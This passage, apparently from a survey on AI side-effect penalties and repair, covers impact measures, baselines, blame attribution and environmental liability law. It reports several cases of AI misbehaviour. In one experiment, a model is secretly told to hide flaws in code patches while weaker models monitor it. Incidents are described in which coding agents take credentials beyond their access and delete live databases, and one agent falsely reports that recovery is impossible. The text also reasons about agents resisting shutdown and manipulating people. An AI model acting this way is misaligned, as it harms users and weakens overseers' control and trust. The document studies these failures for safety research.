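The loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n decisions is at most α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1]/n, where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ* is 1 above λ₀ and η is 0.3, the average loss over 300 decisions can exceed α by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

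In a test of the method on 300 real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches, and each saw only four other files from the project. Without oversight, the system chose a flawed patch 55.0% of the time and solved 29.0% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it chose a flawed patch 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% if it always took the safe default. Meeting the target therefore gave up most of the benefit of the stronger patches.

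Overman and Bayati also compared the adjusted agent with one using AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In 70-step runs, the adjusted agent harmed 61 animals in summer, compared with 88 for the fixed one. In winter, it harmed more animals than the fixed agent (55 compared with 19) but explored more squares (36 compared with 19). They consider the winter result the right trade-off. This result follows from the update rule, which lowers λ after every harmless step until the agent starts to cause harm again.

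The same rule makes repair harder just when it is needed. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ takes 19 harmless steps to return to its earlier level. Until then, the system pushes the agent towards the default more strongly than it did before the harm, which discourages repair because repairing means departing from the default. The proof also assumes that the default never causes a loss, which is false if a harm is getting worse while the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a safe default can be hard to specify and that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes.

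*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies another limit of AUP. AUP protects the agent's own options, so it may charge the agent little or nothing for destroying something that matters only to someone else. The paper proposes ruling out actions that are unacceptable to the people affected and letting the agent pursue its objective with the actions that remain.

Other recent systems penalize individual actions without measuring attainable utility. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for breaking rules along the way, for example by changing something before reading it or repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome broke such rules in nearly every run of the simpler tasks, and the penalty brought violations close to zero. On a harder benchmark, it cut harmful actions by a factor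 of about six. The small model used there rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result does not show how much a more capable agent would lose by following the rules.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the actions of business agents much as an insurer would. An action has a price if it changes something outside the agent, compared with the no-op, and the agent cannot undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. Examples include payments, emails, database writes and refunds, so an agent that returned money it had wrongly taken would be taking another priced action.

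## Telling wanted repair from unwanted undoing

An agent that is penalized once for each action has no incentive to smash a vase it has just rescued, but also none to repair anything. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued against accepting this tradeoff, because people want some of an agent's actions undone. Their argument depends on when the agent receives the penalty.

### The open door and the red light

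Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, or strangers may walk in. The trip is worth 10 points, a broken vase counts as 1 point of deviation, and closing the door takes time worth 0.1 points.

With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent loses about 1 point as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. It can't regain that point later. So the agent leaves the door open and walks on, finishing with 9 points. Closing the door first would leave it with 8.9, or with 7.9 under a measure that also counts gains.

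The initial inaction baseline compares the house with one where the door stayed shut, so a broken vase now loses the agent 1 point at every step. If the walk takes five more steps after the vase breaks, the agent finishes with 5 points by leaving the door open and 9.9 by closing it.

In the red-light example, the car keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car running the light and hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives the whole penalty for the accident at that point. Suppose reaching the destination earns 50 points and the penalty is 20. The agent sets off, because 30 points is better than none, and then gains nothing by stopping, because the accident has become the default. A penalty above 50 stops the agent from setting off at all, even though it could drive there and wait at the light. The initial inaction baseline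 uses a parked car and an unhurt pedestrian for comparison, so the agent can avoid the penalty by braking.

### Results, means and by-products

Krakovna and colleagues think the agent should keep the effects its task was meant to achieve and undo those that were only a means to achieving them. For instance, after cancelling a magazine subscription, it should leave the subscription cancelled but log out of the account it used.

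Some effects are neither the purpose of a task nor a means of completing it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Krakovna discussed an example from the host, Daniel Filan, in which an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that then pollutes its surroundings. The pollution follows from the finished plant, just as longer lives follow from a cure for cancer. People want the agent to clean up the pollution but not to undo the longer lives, although both result from a completed task.

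### Paying for as long as the result lasts

Krakovna and colleagues favour keeping the initial inaction baseline, which rewards undoing of every kind, and using the task reward to protect the result of the task. The designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of for the act of rescuing it.

Let w be that payment and d the deviation that the result causes. While the result stands, the agent receives w − βd per step. If the agent undoes the result, the world matches the baseline again and it receives nothing. Keeping the result is therefore better, however many steps remain, whenever

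w > βd

If undoing the result takes effort, a somewhat lower payment may be enough.

In the three-state vase example with discounted relative reachability, the agent incurred a penalty βd of 0.01 points for each step it kept the vase safe. This was enough to make it break the vase after collecting its single reward of 50 points. Spreading that reward over the 20 steps of the run gives the agent 2.5 points per step. It then finishes with 49.80 points if it keeps the vase safe, but only 2.49 if it breaks it on the second step. Under the measure that counts gains as well as losses, the penalty was 1.01 points per step, so a reward of 2.5 per step is still enough to make keeping the vase safe the better choice.

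The reward protects only the effect it is given for. Rewarding the agent for every step on which a cure for cancer exists would make it keep the cure, but would not stop it from offsetting the fall in deaths, as in Yudkowsky's example. The condition has to hold separately for every wanted effect that the agent could undo by itself. Filan doubted that anyone could list all the good consequences of a cure for cancer or of inventing the internet, and Krakovna was unsure too.

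Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this remedy. One is that a reward high enough to protect the result may also lead the agent to tolerate the harm that comes with it. Suppose the agent gains 5 points for each step the power plant runs and loses 1 for the pollution. It could fit a filter, but only by stopping the plant for ten steps. Stopping would lose 40 points and the filter would then save 1 point per step, so the agent fits it only if the plant will run for more than 40 further steps. If the reward were 1.5 points, stopping would lose only 5 points, and the filter would make up for that after 5 steps.

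The designer should therefore set w only slightly above βd. But this requires knowing how much of the deviation comes from the result and how much from its side effects, and a designer who knew this could exempt the result from the penalty instead. Because relative reachability never exceeds 1, setting w above β always protects the result, but it can also outweigh the penalty for any side effect that the agent cannot separate from the result.

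Lindner and colleagues also point out that in many tasks the agent earns reward bit by bit and never reaches a finished state. A delivery agent might earn a point for each parcel. To stop it from taking parcels back, the designer would have to keep rewarding it for every parcel it had ever delivered, including those that customers had since opened and thrown away. If the reward ended when a customer moved the parcel, the agent would have a reason to stop the customer from moving it.

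Their remaining objection concerns shutdown. An agent that has already collected a single reward loses nothing more if someone switches it off. The agent with the vase loses 2.49 points for every step it misses, or about 37 points if someone switches it off with 15 steps left, so it has a reason to resist. In principle, the designer could give the agent the remaining total at shutdown if the result is still in place. The amount would have to be about right, because too little leaves the agent a reason to resist and too much gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

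### Restarting the baseline

Krakovna also suggested restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task. Until the task reward arrives, the formula uses the initial inaction baseline. After that, the baseline is what would happen from the state of the world at that point if the agent did nothing further.

This works for both the vase and the door. Once the agent has rescued the vase and collected its 50 points, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. If the agent breaks the vase on the next step, it loses 1 point on each of the 19 remaining steps and finishes with about 31. The agent going to the store opens the door before earning its reward, so it still gains by closing the door.

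But the restart also cancels the charge for any harm the agent has not yet repaired. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step that a vase stays broken. If it breaks the vase two steps before it finishes, it loses only 2 points, so it won't make a repair that uses up 3. The designer can prevent this by forecasting the remaining harm at the restart and charging for all of it, which gives the agent a reason to repair the vase before it collects its reward. If the repair becomes possible only after that, the agent again has no reason to make it.

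The power plant example shows this weakness. The agent earns its reward for completing the plant, which resets the baseline before the pollution starts, so the new baseline already includes a polluting plant. A forecast could be used to penalize the agent for the pollution in advance, but the agent would then have no reason to clean up, just as the driver had no reason to brake. The method also needs rewards to be rare. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the idea "a bit hacky" and did not offer it as a solution.

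Naiff and Goel consider restarting on a schedule instead. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps, compares its outcome with doing nothing over the same period, and then starts over. Such an agent would close the door it had just opened but would not reverse something it did a year ago. A fixed period is a crude substitute for knowing the purpose of the task. The agent could still put the vase back on the belt within the period, and it would not be penalized for harm that appears after the period ends.

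### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also proposed a different way to measure side effects. On this view, breaking a vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to do tasks it might be given later.

Each possible future task is to reach a particular state. The formula imagines two agents setting out for it, one from the actual world and one from the initial inaction baseline. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward depends on when both are there:

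future-task reward = β × D × average of γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps from the actual world, n′ is the number from the baseline, and the average is over all the tasks. The weight D is 1 − γ during the current task and 1 when it ends. If putting flowers in the vase takes five steps in both worlds and γ is 0.99, that task contributes 0.951 to the average. If the agent has broken the vase beyond repair, the task contributes nothing. Because of the waiting rule, the agent earns nothing extra for keeping a task possible when it would have become impossible without the agent.

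In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, because

γ^max(n, n′) = γ^n′ − max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0)

The first term on the right depends only on the baseline. When the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent cannot affect this term. The second term, averaged over all the tasks, is relative reachability. With the stepwise baseline, the first term would matter because the agent's actions shape the next baseline. The agent would gain by keeping open options that other people were about to use up.

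The weight D affects the agent's incentives. Relative reachability counts every step fully, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. In a ten-step task with γ at 0.99, the future-task method puts about 90% of the weight on the state the agent leaves behind. That gives the agent a strong reason to repair harm before it finishes but little reason to do it promptly, and what people lose in the meantime hardly counts.

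The method does not distinguish wanted from unwanted undoing. In the three-state vase example, the only future task the baseline agent could complete is reaching the broken vase. The average is 0.333 if the vase is broken and 0.330 if it is safe, because a safe vase is one step away from being broken, so the agent again gains by breaking the vase it rescued. In a summary of the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the method does not remove the incentive to offset, and that the designer has to specify in the reward function whatever the agent should not undo.

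Krakovna and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about repair, because none of the five gridworlds they used to test the method contained a door to close or a result that the agent might reverse. In the hardest gridworld, where an agent collects three coins from among three boxes, agents without the extra reward caused an average of 3 side effects per run. Calculating the extra reward exactly ran out of memory, but estimating it with a neural network reduced the average to 1.04.

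A bad baseline can also remove the incentive. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri imagine that a hostile AI would destroy the Earth if the agent did nothing. Almost no future task is possible in that baseline, so the extra reward falls to zero and no longer restrains the agent, even if the agent has prevented the disaster. They did not test this, but it follows from the formula. The same problem arises in smaller rescues. If an agent puts out a fire that would have burned down a house, it has no reason to repair any furniture it breaks in the process, because the furniture would have burned anyway.

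### Proposals since 2021

Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline and sketched one based on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent could undo anything except what follows from the goal state. The intact vase follows from the rescue, so the agent would have to leave it intact. The open door comes before the agent reaches the store, so the agent could close it. But the pollution also follows from the finished power plant, so the rule would stop the agent from cleaning it up. They left open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

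*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proposes a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the agent loses reward for each step away from the baseline and regains it for each step back, as in potential-based shaping. An agent that knocks over a chair and picks it up ends with no penalty, but so does one that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. The designer therefore still has to use the task reward to keep the vase safe.

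*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) considers an agent that is uncertain what people want and learns its true objective only later. Until then, the agent does best by balancing the reward it has been given against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. Such an agent would probably keep a rescued vase intact, since it could still break a whole vase later but could not restore a broken one. It would do worse on tasks that are meant to limit its options. For example, after earning a reward for giving up its access to a database, it could gain by restoring that access.

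Researchers who study rules and obligations approach the problem without a baseline. They use *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which are duties that come into force when someone breaks another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, must make sure that someone places an order. Under this approach, repair is called for when a duty has been broken, as when an agent leaves the front door open, but not when it cancels a subscription on request. The paper also shows how to check that an agent has such a duty. Its agent was supposed to reach a checkpoint but could slip towards a playground. The researchers forced it to move towards the playground, then verified that it would try to return to the start.

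Training an agent to fulfil these duties requires penalties of different sizes. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) found that its method punished an agent equally for every action that broke the original duty, so the agent had no reason to choose the one that made amends. A designer could add a further penalty for failing to repair. If the agent loses 1 point for the breach and 1 more for leaving it unrepaired, then breaking something and repairing it loses 1 point instead of 2. The agent has a reason to repair, but gains nothing by breaking things in order to repair them. This approach still requires someone to write down every duty in advance.

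*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies software agents' actions by whether their effects can be exactly restored, compensated for, recovered from only with difficulty, or not reversed at all. To justify a claim that it can restore something, an agent needs the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested method and a way to protect work done since. The last requirement addresses Naiff and Goel's worry about late reversals. The classification covers only whether an agent can undo a change, so it would not stop an agent from undoing the result it was asked for. An agent asked to cancel a subscription, for example, may be able to restore it easily.

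Lindner and colleagues' conclusion therefore still seems correct. None of these proposals separates wanted repair from unwanted undoing unless someone states which effects matter. Some researchers still use the stepwise baseline, which removes both, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does.

### Human judgment about what matters

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful measure of impact probably cannot be neutral about human values. In one example from the interview, which comes from Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it might be special in some way. The physical change looks much the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the water was for can tell whether there is anything to repair.

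A measure that ignores values can also make harm worse. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the formula penalizes a kilogram of oxygen as much as a kilogram of poison.

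If designers need human judgments anyway, they might as well teach the agent everything people value and drop the separate penalty. Krakovna was not certain that a separate penalty was easier to build, but thought it might make the reward function easier to inspect. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about whether a change is large than about whether it is good.

Language models offer a more direct way to use such judgments, since an agent that can read a request can often infer that its user wants the door closed and the subscription left cancelled. Li and colleagues used their 1,130 human comparisons to train a model that ranks recovery plans. On 50 computer tasks that began in a harmful state, human judges rated the recoveries the model selected 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. But Li and colleagues assumed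 that a separate classifier had already labelled the state as harmful, so the agent never had to decide whether a change was damage or the result its user wanted.

People may also disagree about whether a change should be undone. Naiff and Goel suggest treating a change as large if anyone affected considers it large. The rule works well for deciding what an agent should avoid, but it produces conflicting answers about repair. If one person wants a change reversed and another has come to depend on it, leaving it and undoing it both count as large, so the agent has to ask someone with the authority to choose.

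## Limiting what the agent may repair

An agent that can tell damage from a wanted result still has to know which damage it should repair. If it has a reason to make repairs, it may treat changes made by other people as damage. It may also take more access than its task requires because the access would make a repair easier, or keep guarding everything it has worked on.

### The diner's sushi

Researchers say that an agent *interferes* when it stops changes made by people or nature because they count as deviation from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by going through the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt, or by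 an equally short route that leaves the dish alone.

With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the food off the belt and scored 0 on a hidden scale where 1 is the best possible result. With either inaction baseline, agents using the same measures left the food on the belt and scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the food there, so the side-effect penalty made behaviour worse when it used the starting-state baseline.

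The sushi is uneaten at the start of the run. Once the diner eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and the formula counts each of those states as a loss. The agent avoids the loss by taking the sushi away. With an inaction baseline, the diner also eats the sushi in the world used for comparison, so eating it adds nothing to the penalty.

The simpler unreachability measure passed the test even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent could never get back to the exact starting state, so its penalty stayed at the maximum whatever it did, and it had nothing to gain by taking the dish. The result is therefore not evidence that the measure makes an agent respect other people's choices.

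Rohin Shah and others proposed a reward based on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings as they like them. It also uses the starting state for comparison, so Krakovna and colleagues expected it to make agents interfere with changes they hadn't caused. A repair bonus based on the starting state would have the same fault, since an agent could earn it by replacing a meal that somebody had eaten.

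### More access and a longer watch

An agent can often fix a problem more easily if it has more access. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 after a coding agent gained more access while trying to fix an error. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It searched unrelated files instead of stopping, and found a token that gave it full access. It then tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data and recent backups.

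The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account, which may be wrong. But the search for a token fits a wider pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and began searching settings files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager models and says it documented the pattern in the system card, or published report, for Claude Opus 4.6.

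A continuing penalty for damage can also give an agent a reason to guard things it has finished with. Suppose the agent moves a vase to a shelf, where a visitor might knock it over. Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase would have stayed safe in its old place, so the agent is penalized if the visitor breaks it. At the earlier rate of 0.1 points per step, the penalty for a permanent breakage totals 10 points. If the chance of an accident is 5%, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 points to prevent it. An agent that has moved 100 such objects would give up as much as 50 points, which is all the agent in the sushi restaurant could earn. To protect them, it might lock the room, keep its access after the task ends or resist being switched off.

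The designer can limit this by ending the agent's responsibility at a handover. The agent tells the owner what it moved and where, and once the owner accepts the new arrangement, later accidents no longer count against the agent. The owner has to agree, because otherwise the agent could avoid a penalty just by reporting the damage.

### Restraining others or shifting the blame

Turner called an agent's tendency to control everything that might count against it "clinginess". Turner's post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, written before AUP, describes a dilemma. If an agent is penalized for every effect, including what other people do, it gains by restraining those people, but if it is penalized only for its own effects, it gains by getting other people to do the damage.

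A duty to repair raises the same dilemma. If the agent must repair all the damage around it, it has a reason to stop people from using their own things. If it must repair only the damage it causes, it can avoid the duty by persuading someone else to cause the damage.

Turner looked for a test to identify the agent's own effects. For a single choice, comparing the action with inaction is enough, but over a longer period, people may change their plans after seeing what the agent does. Turner therefore tried holding people's actions fixed and removing only the agent's.

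That fails when a person's choice depends on something the agent did earlier. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person who could not otherwise have broken it decides to smash it. The vase would not have broken without the push, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. Turner's final version repeats the comparison at each step of the agent's plan and counts an effect only if it also occurs in the actual outcome. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it in time is therefore not penalized.

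Turner concluded that this version solved clinginess but left the agent free to manipulate people. An agent might force someone at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something harmless and the person might then freely decide to break the vase. Turner found no way to distinguish the two cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna replied that penalizing an agent for people's reactions might simply make it careful about influencing people rather than lead it to immobilize them, since immobilizing them would itself be a very large effect. Krakovna saw a different tradeoff, in which the stepwise baseline discourages offsetting but not manipulation and the initial inaction baseline does the reverse.

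The initial inaction baseline can also encourage interference, even though it passed the sushi test. It passed only because the diner would have eaten the meal anyway. Krakovna noted that after an agent deflects an asteroid, everything the survivors do counts as deviation from the baseline.

### Deciding who caused the harm

If an agent must repair only its own harm, someone has to decide which harm that is. The simplest test is whether the harm would have happened without the agent. But suppose two agents delete the same file at the same moment. Either deletion alone would have removed the file, so by this test neither agent caused the loss, and neither has to restore the file.

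*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a test that handles this case. Under this test, an agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions together guarantee the harm, but the other members' actions alone would not have guaranteed it. Each of the two agents guarantees the loss of the file by itself, so both are responsible.

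Mu and Najib also calculate how much responsibility each agent bears. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance.

| Which cars brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the second | 0.6 |
| Only the first | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.12 |

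By braking, the first car would have cut the chance of a crash by 0.8, and the second would have cut it by 0.4. A designer who charged each car for the whole of its effect would charge for 1.2 crashes when only one happened. Mu and Najib instead use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. For two cars, it averages what each car's failure to brake adds when the other car brakes and when it does not:

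first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither car is penalized for it.

Shares like these can be used to divide a charge but not a repair, because one agent has to do the whole repair. A designer could assign the repair to whichever agent can do it most safely and divide the charge among the agents according to their responsibility.

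Real incidents often have joint causes. At PocketOS, the agent sent the command, but someone had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The cloud provider's system also let the same command erase the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The people involved may also disagree about the cause. Amazon blamed human error after one of its AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment and caused a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*.

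Some harms arise only when several agents act together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that each move a large shelf through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no trouble, but several at once block the way for people. A central monitor divides the penalty for this among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf.

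Their formula still assigns part of the penalty to a robot that could not have reduced it. Suppose the penalty is 10, the highest possible, and one robot could have cut it to 2 while another had no way to lower it. The first robot's share is about 6.4 and the second's is about 3.6. A duty to repair based on these shares would fall partly on an agent that could not have prevented the harm.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several methods of assigning blame and concluded that none is best, because the properties people want from them conflict. The designer therefore has to choose one that suits the purpose. For repair, assigning an agent too much blame is probably worse than assigning it too little, since an agent that wrongly believes it caused a harm may undo somebody else's work.

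### What the agent may touch

A designer can avoid some of these questions by limiting which things the agent may change, whoever caused the harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested such limits on agents that helped one another without being asked. They studied favours rather than repairs, but an agent that fixes other people's problems oversteps in much the same way.

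Two agents worked in a shared code repository, each with its own tasks and score. One agent often needed a change to a file that the other owned. A reviewer was supposed to approve such changes but stopped responding after the first two tasks. The owner could still make the change, and did so as a favour in 58.8% of runs across four models.

Some tasks were designed so that the obvious edit would break a service belonging to an absent third team, although a safe alternative always existed. On these tasks, 43.7% of the favours harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in up to 75.2%.

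Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm in 200 trap tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In one condition, both agents lost 10 points whenever a test of the absent team's services failed. In two others, they lost no points and instead received feedback before the next task. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible. Causal feedback also identified the exact edit that caused a failure, by undoing that edit alone and checking whether the test then passed.

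| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also made the agents less willing to help. In one case, an agent made a safe edit without the penalty, but with the penalty it said it approved the same edit and did not make it. With causal feedback, the agents did about as many harmful favours as with the penalty, but 31 more harmless ones.

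This suggests that agents caused much of the harm because they did not know about it, and that telling them exactly what they broke can work about as well as penalizing them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the agents facing it also received a record of past losses. Choudhury and colleagues also only told the agents the rules and did not train them on these scores, so the results do not show what an agent would learn from thousands of such penalties.

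Rules about permission had stronger effects. In a separate set of runs that mixed trap tasks with harmless ones, owners did favours on 86% of tasks. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners saw the requests in the shared channel and still did favours on 61% of tasks. When they told agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed, the favours stopped, but an agent that needed a change to the other agent's file could then almost never finish its task.

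A reviewer who always responded worked better than either rule. Favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and the agents that needed changes completed 93% of their tasks instead of 54%. The comparison covered only 100 tasks per condition, but it suggests agents overstep less when they can get an answer.

An agent that may change only what its task needs cannot repair its own side effects, because side effects are by definition changes the task did not need. The designer can make one exception, for things the agent has changed according to a log it cannot edit. The agent's own belief is not enough, because it can be wrong. Anthropic lists agents mistaking a branch (a separate line of work on a program) for their own as one cause of dangerous actions. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

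### When to ask and when to report

An agent should ask before making a repair that could affect other people's work or that can't be undone. Anthropic applies a rule like this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. The checker treats anything the agent decided to do itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. By default, it blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent did not create. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The checker would have stopped it, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

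In a test on 52 real cases of overreach, the checker let 17% through. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Repair is especially prone to this mistake, because a user who says "fix it" has approved the goal but may not have considered how the agent would achieve it.

Asking a person about every command does not work well either. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their ordinary ones. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful over time, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Simon Willison, a software developer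 who writes about AI, agreed that people tire of constant requests. He also pointed out that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People review plans more carefully than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. So an agent that has caused harm should probably submit one plan for the whole repair, much as a polluter may need an authority's approval before restoring a river.

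Waiting for approval can make the harm worse if it is still spreading. If an agent has started a program that is deleting files, it should stop the program at once, since doing so requires no new access and affects nobody else's work. The agent can then ask before restoring the files.

The agent should report the problem without trying to repair it when someone else caused the harm, when the agent cannot tell who did, or when the repair needs access that nobody has given it. At PocketOS, the agent could have reported the mismatched credential and left it alone.

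In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later said that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. That explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but it is consistent with the agent seeing an apparent fault and acting on it without permission.

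The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent's false report, a reversible harm could have become permanent. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

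Safety measures may need a different rule. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that accepts or assists people's attempts to correct it. They want the agent to repair broken safety measures, such as its shutdown button, "or at least to notify programmers". This applies no matter who broke them, presumably because people rely on these measures to correct everything else the agent does.

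An agent that can repair its own shutdown button can probably disable it too. Rewarding the repair would give the agent a reason to break the button and fix it repeatedly. Similarly, Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that receives too much reward for being shut down might cause harm on purpose so that people press the button. An agent can report damage to the button without having access to it, and the programmers can then decide who should repair it.

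## How environmental law makes polluters repair damage

Under environmental law, a company that pollutes a river has to pay to restore it and earns nothing for doing so, so it has no reason to pollute the river in order to clean it up.

The main European example, the European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), makes businesses and other operators prevent and repair serious damage to water, land, and protected species and habitats. Two comparable US laws are the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (Superfund), which covers hazardous substances, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which covers oil spills. According to the Federal Register (1996), the US government's official journal, the Oil Pollution Act aims to return damaged resources to their baseline and to compensate for what nature and the public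 lose in the meantime.

### Containing the damage and finding who is liable

Under the directive, an operator whose activity is about to cause damage must act without delay to prevent it, and must inform the authorities if the threat remains. Once damage occurs, the operator must report it and take all practicable steps to contain it. The operator can do this containment work without permission, but an authority must approve its plan for restoring the site.

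The authority also has to establish who caused the damage. For listed hazardous activities, such as running landfills, making dangerous chemicals and transporting dangerous goods, the operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong. For any other activity, the operator is liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if it was at fault or negligent.

An operator doesn't have to bear the cost if it proves that someone else caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures, or that the damage resulted from obeying a compulsory government order. If it has already paid for repairs, the state must help it recover what it spent, but the operator makes no profit on the repair.

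Member states may also excuse a careful operator if its permit expressly allowed the emission, or if nobody could have known at the time that the activity was likely to cause damage. About half have adopted each defence, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

Superfund makes more people liable. Under the liability section of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the government can pursue the present owner of a site, whoever owned or ran it when the waste arrived, whoever arranged for the disposal, and any transporter who chose the site. The present owner may have to pay for waste that someone else left. The main defences are that the release was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, or an unrelated third party against whom the owner had taken proper precautions.

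### Setting the baseline

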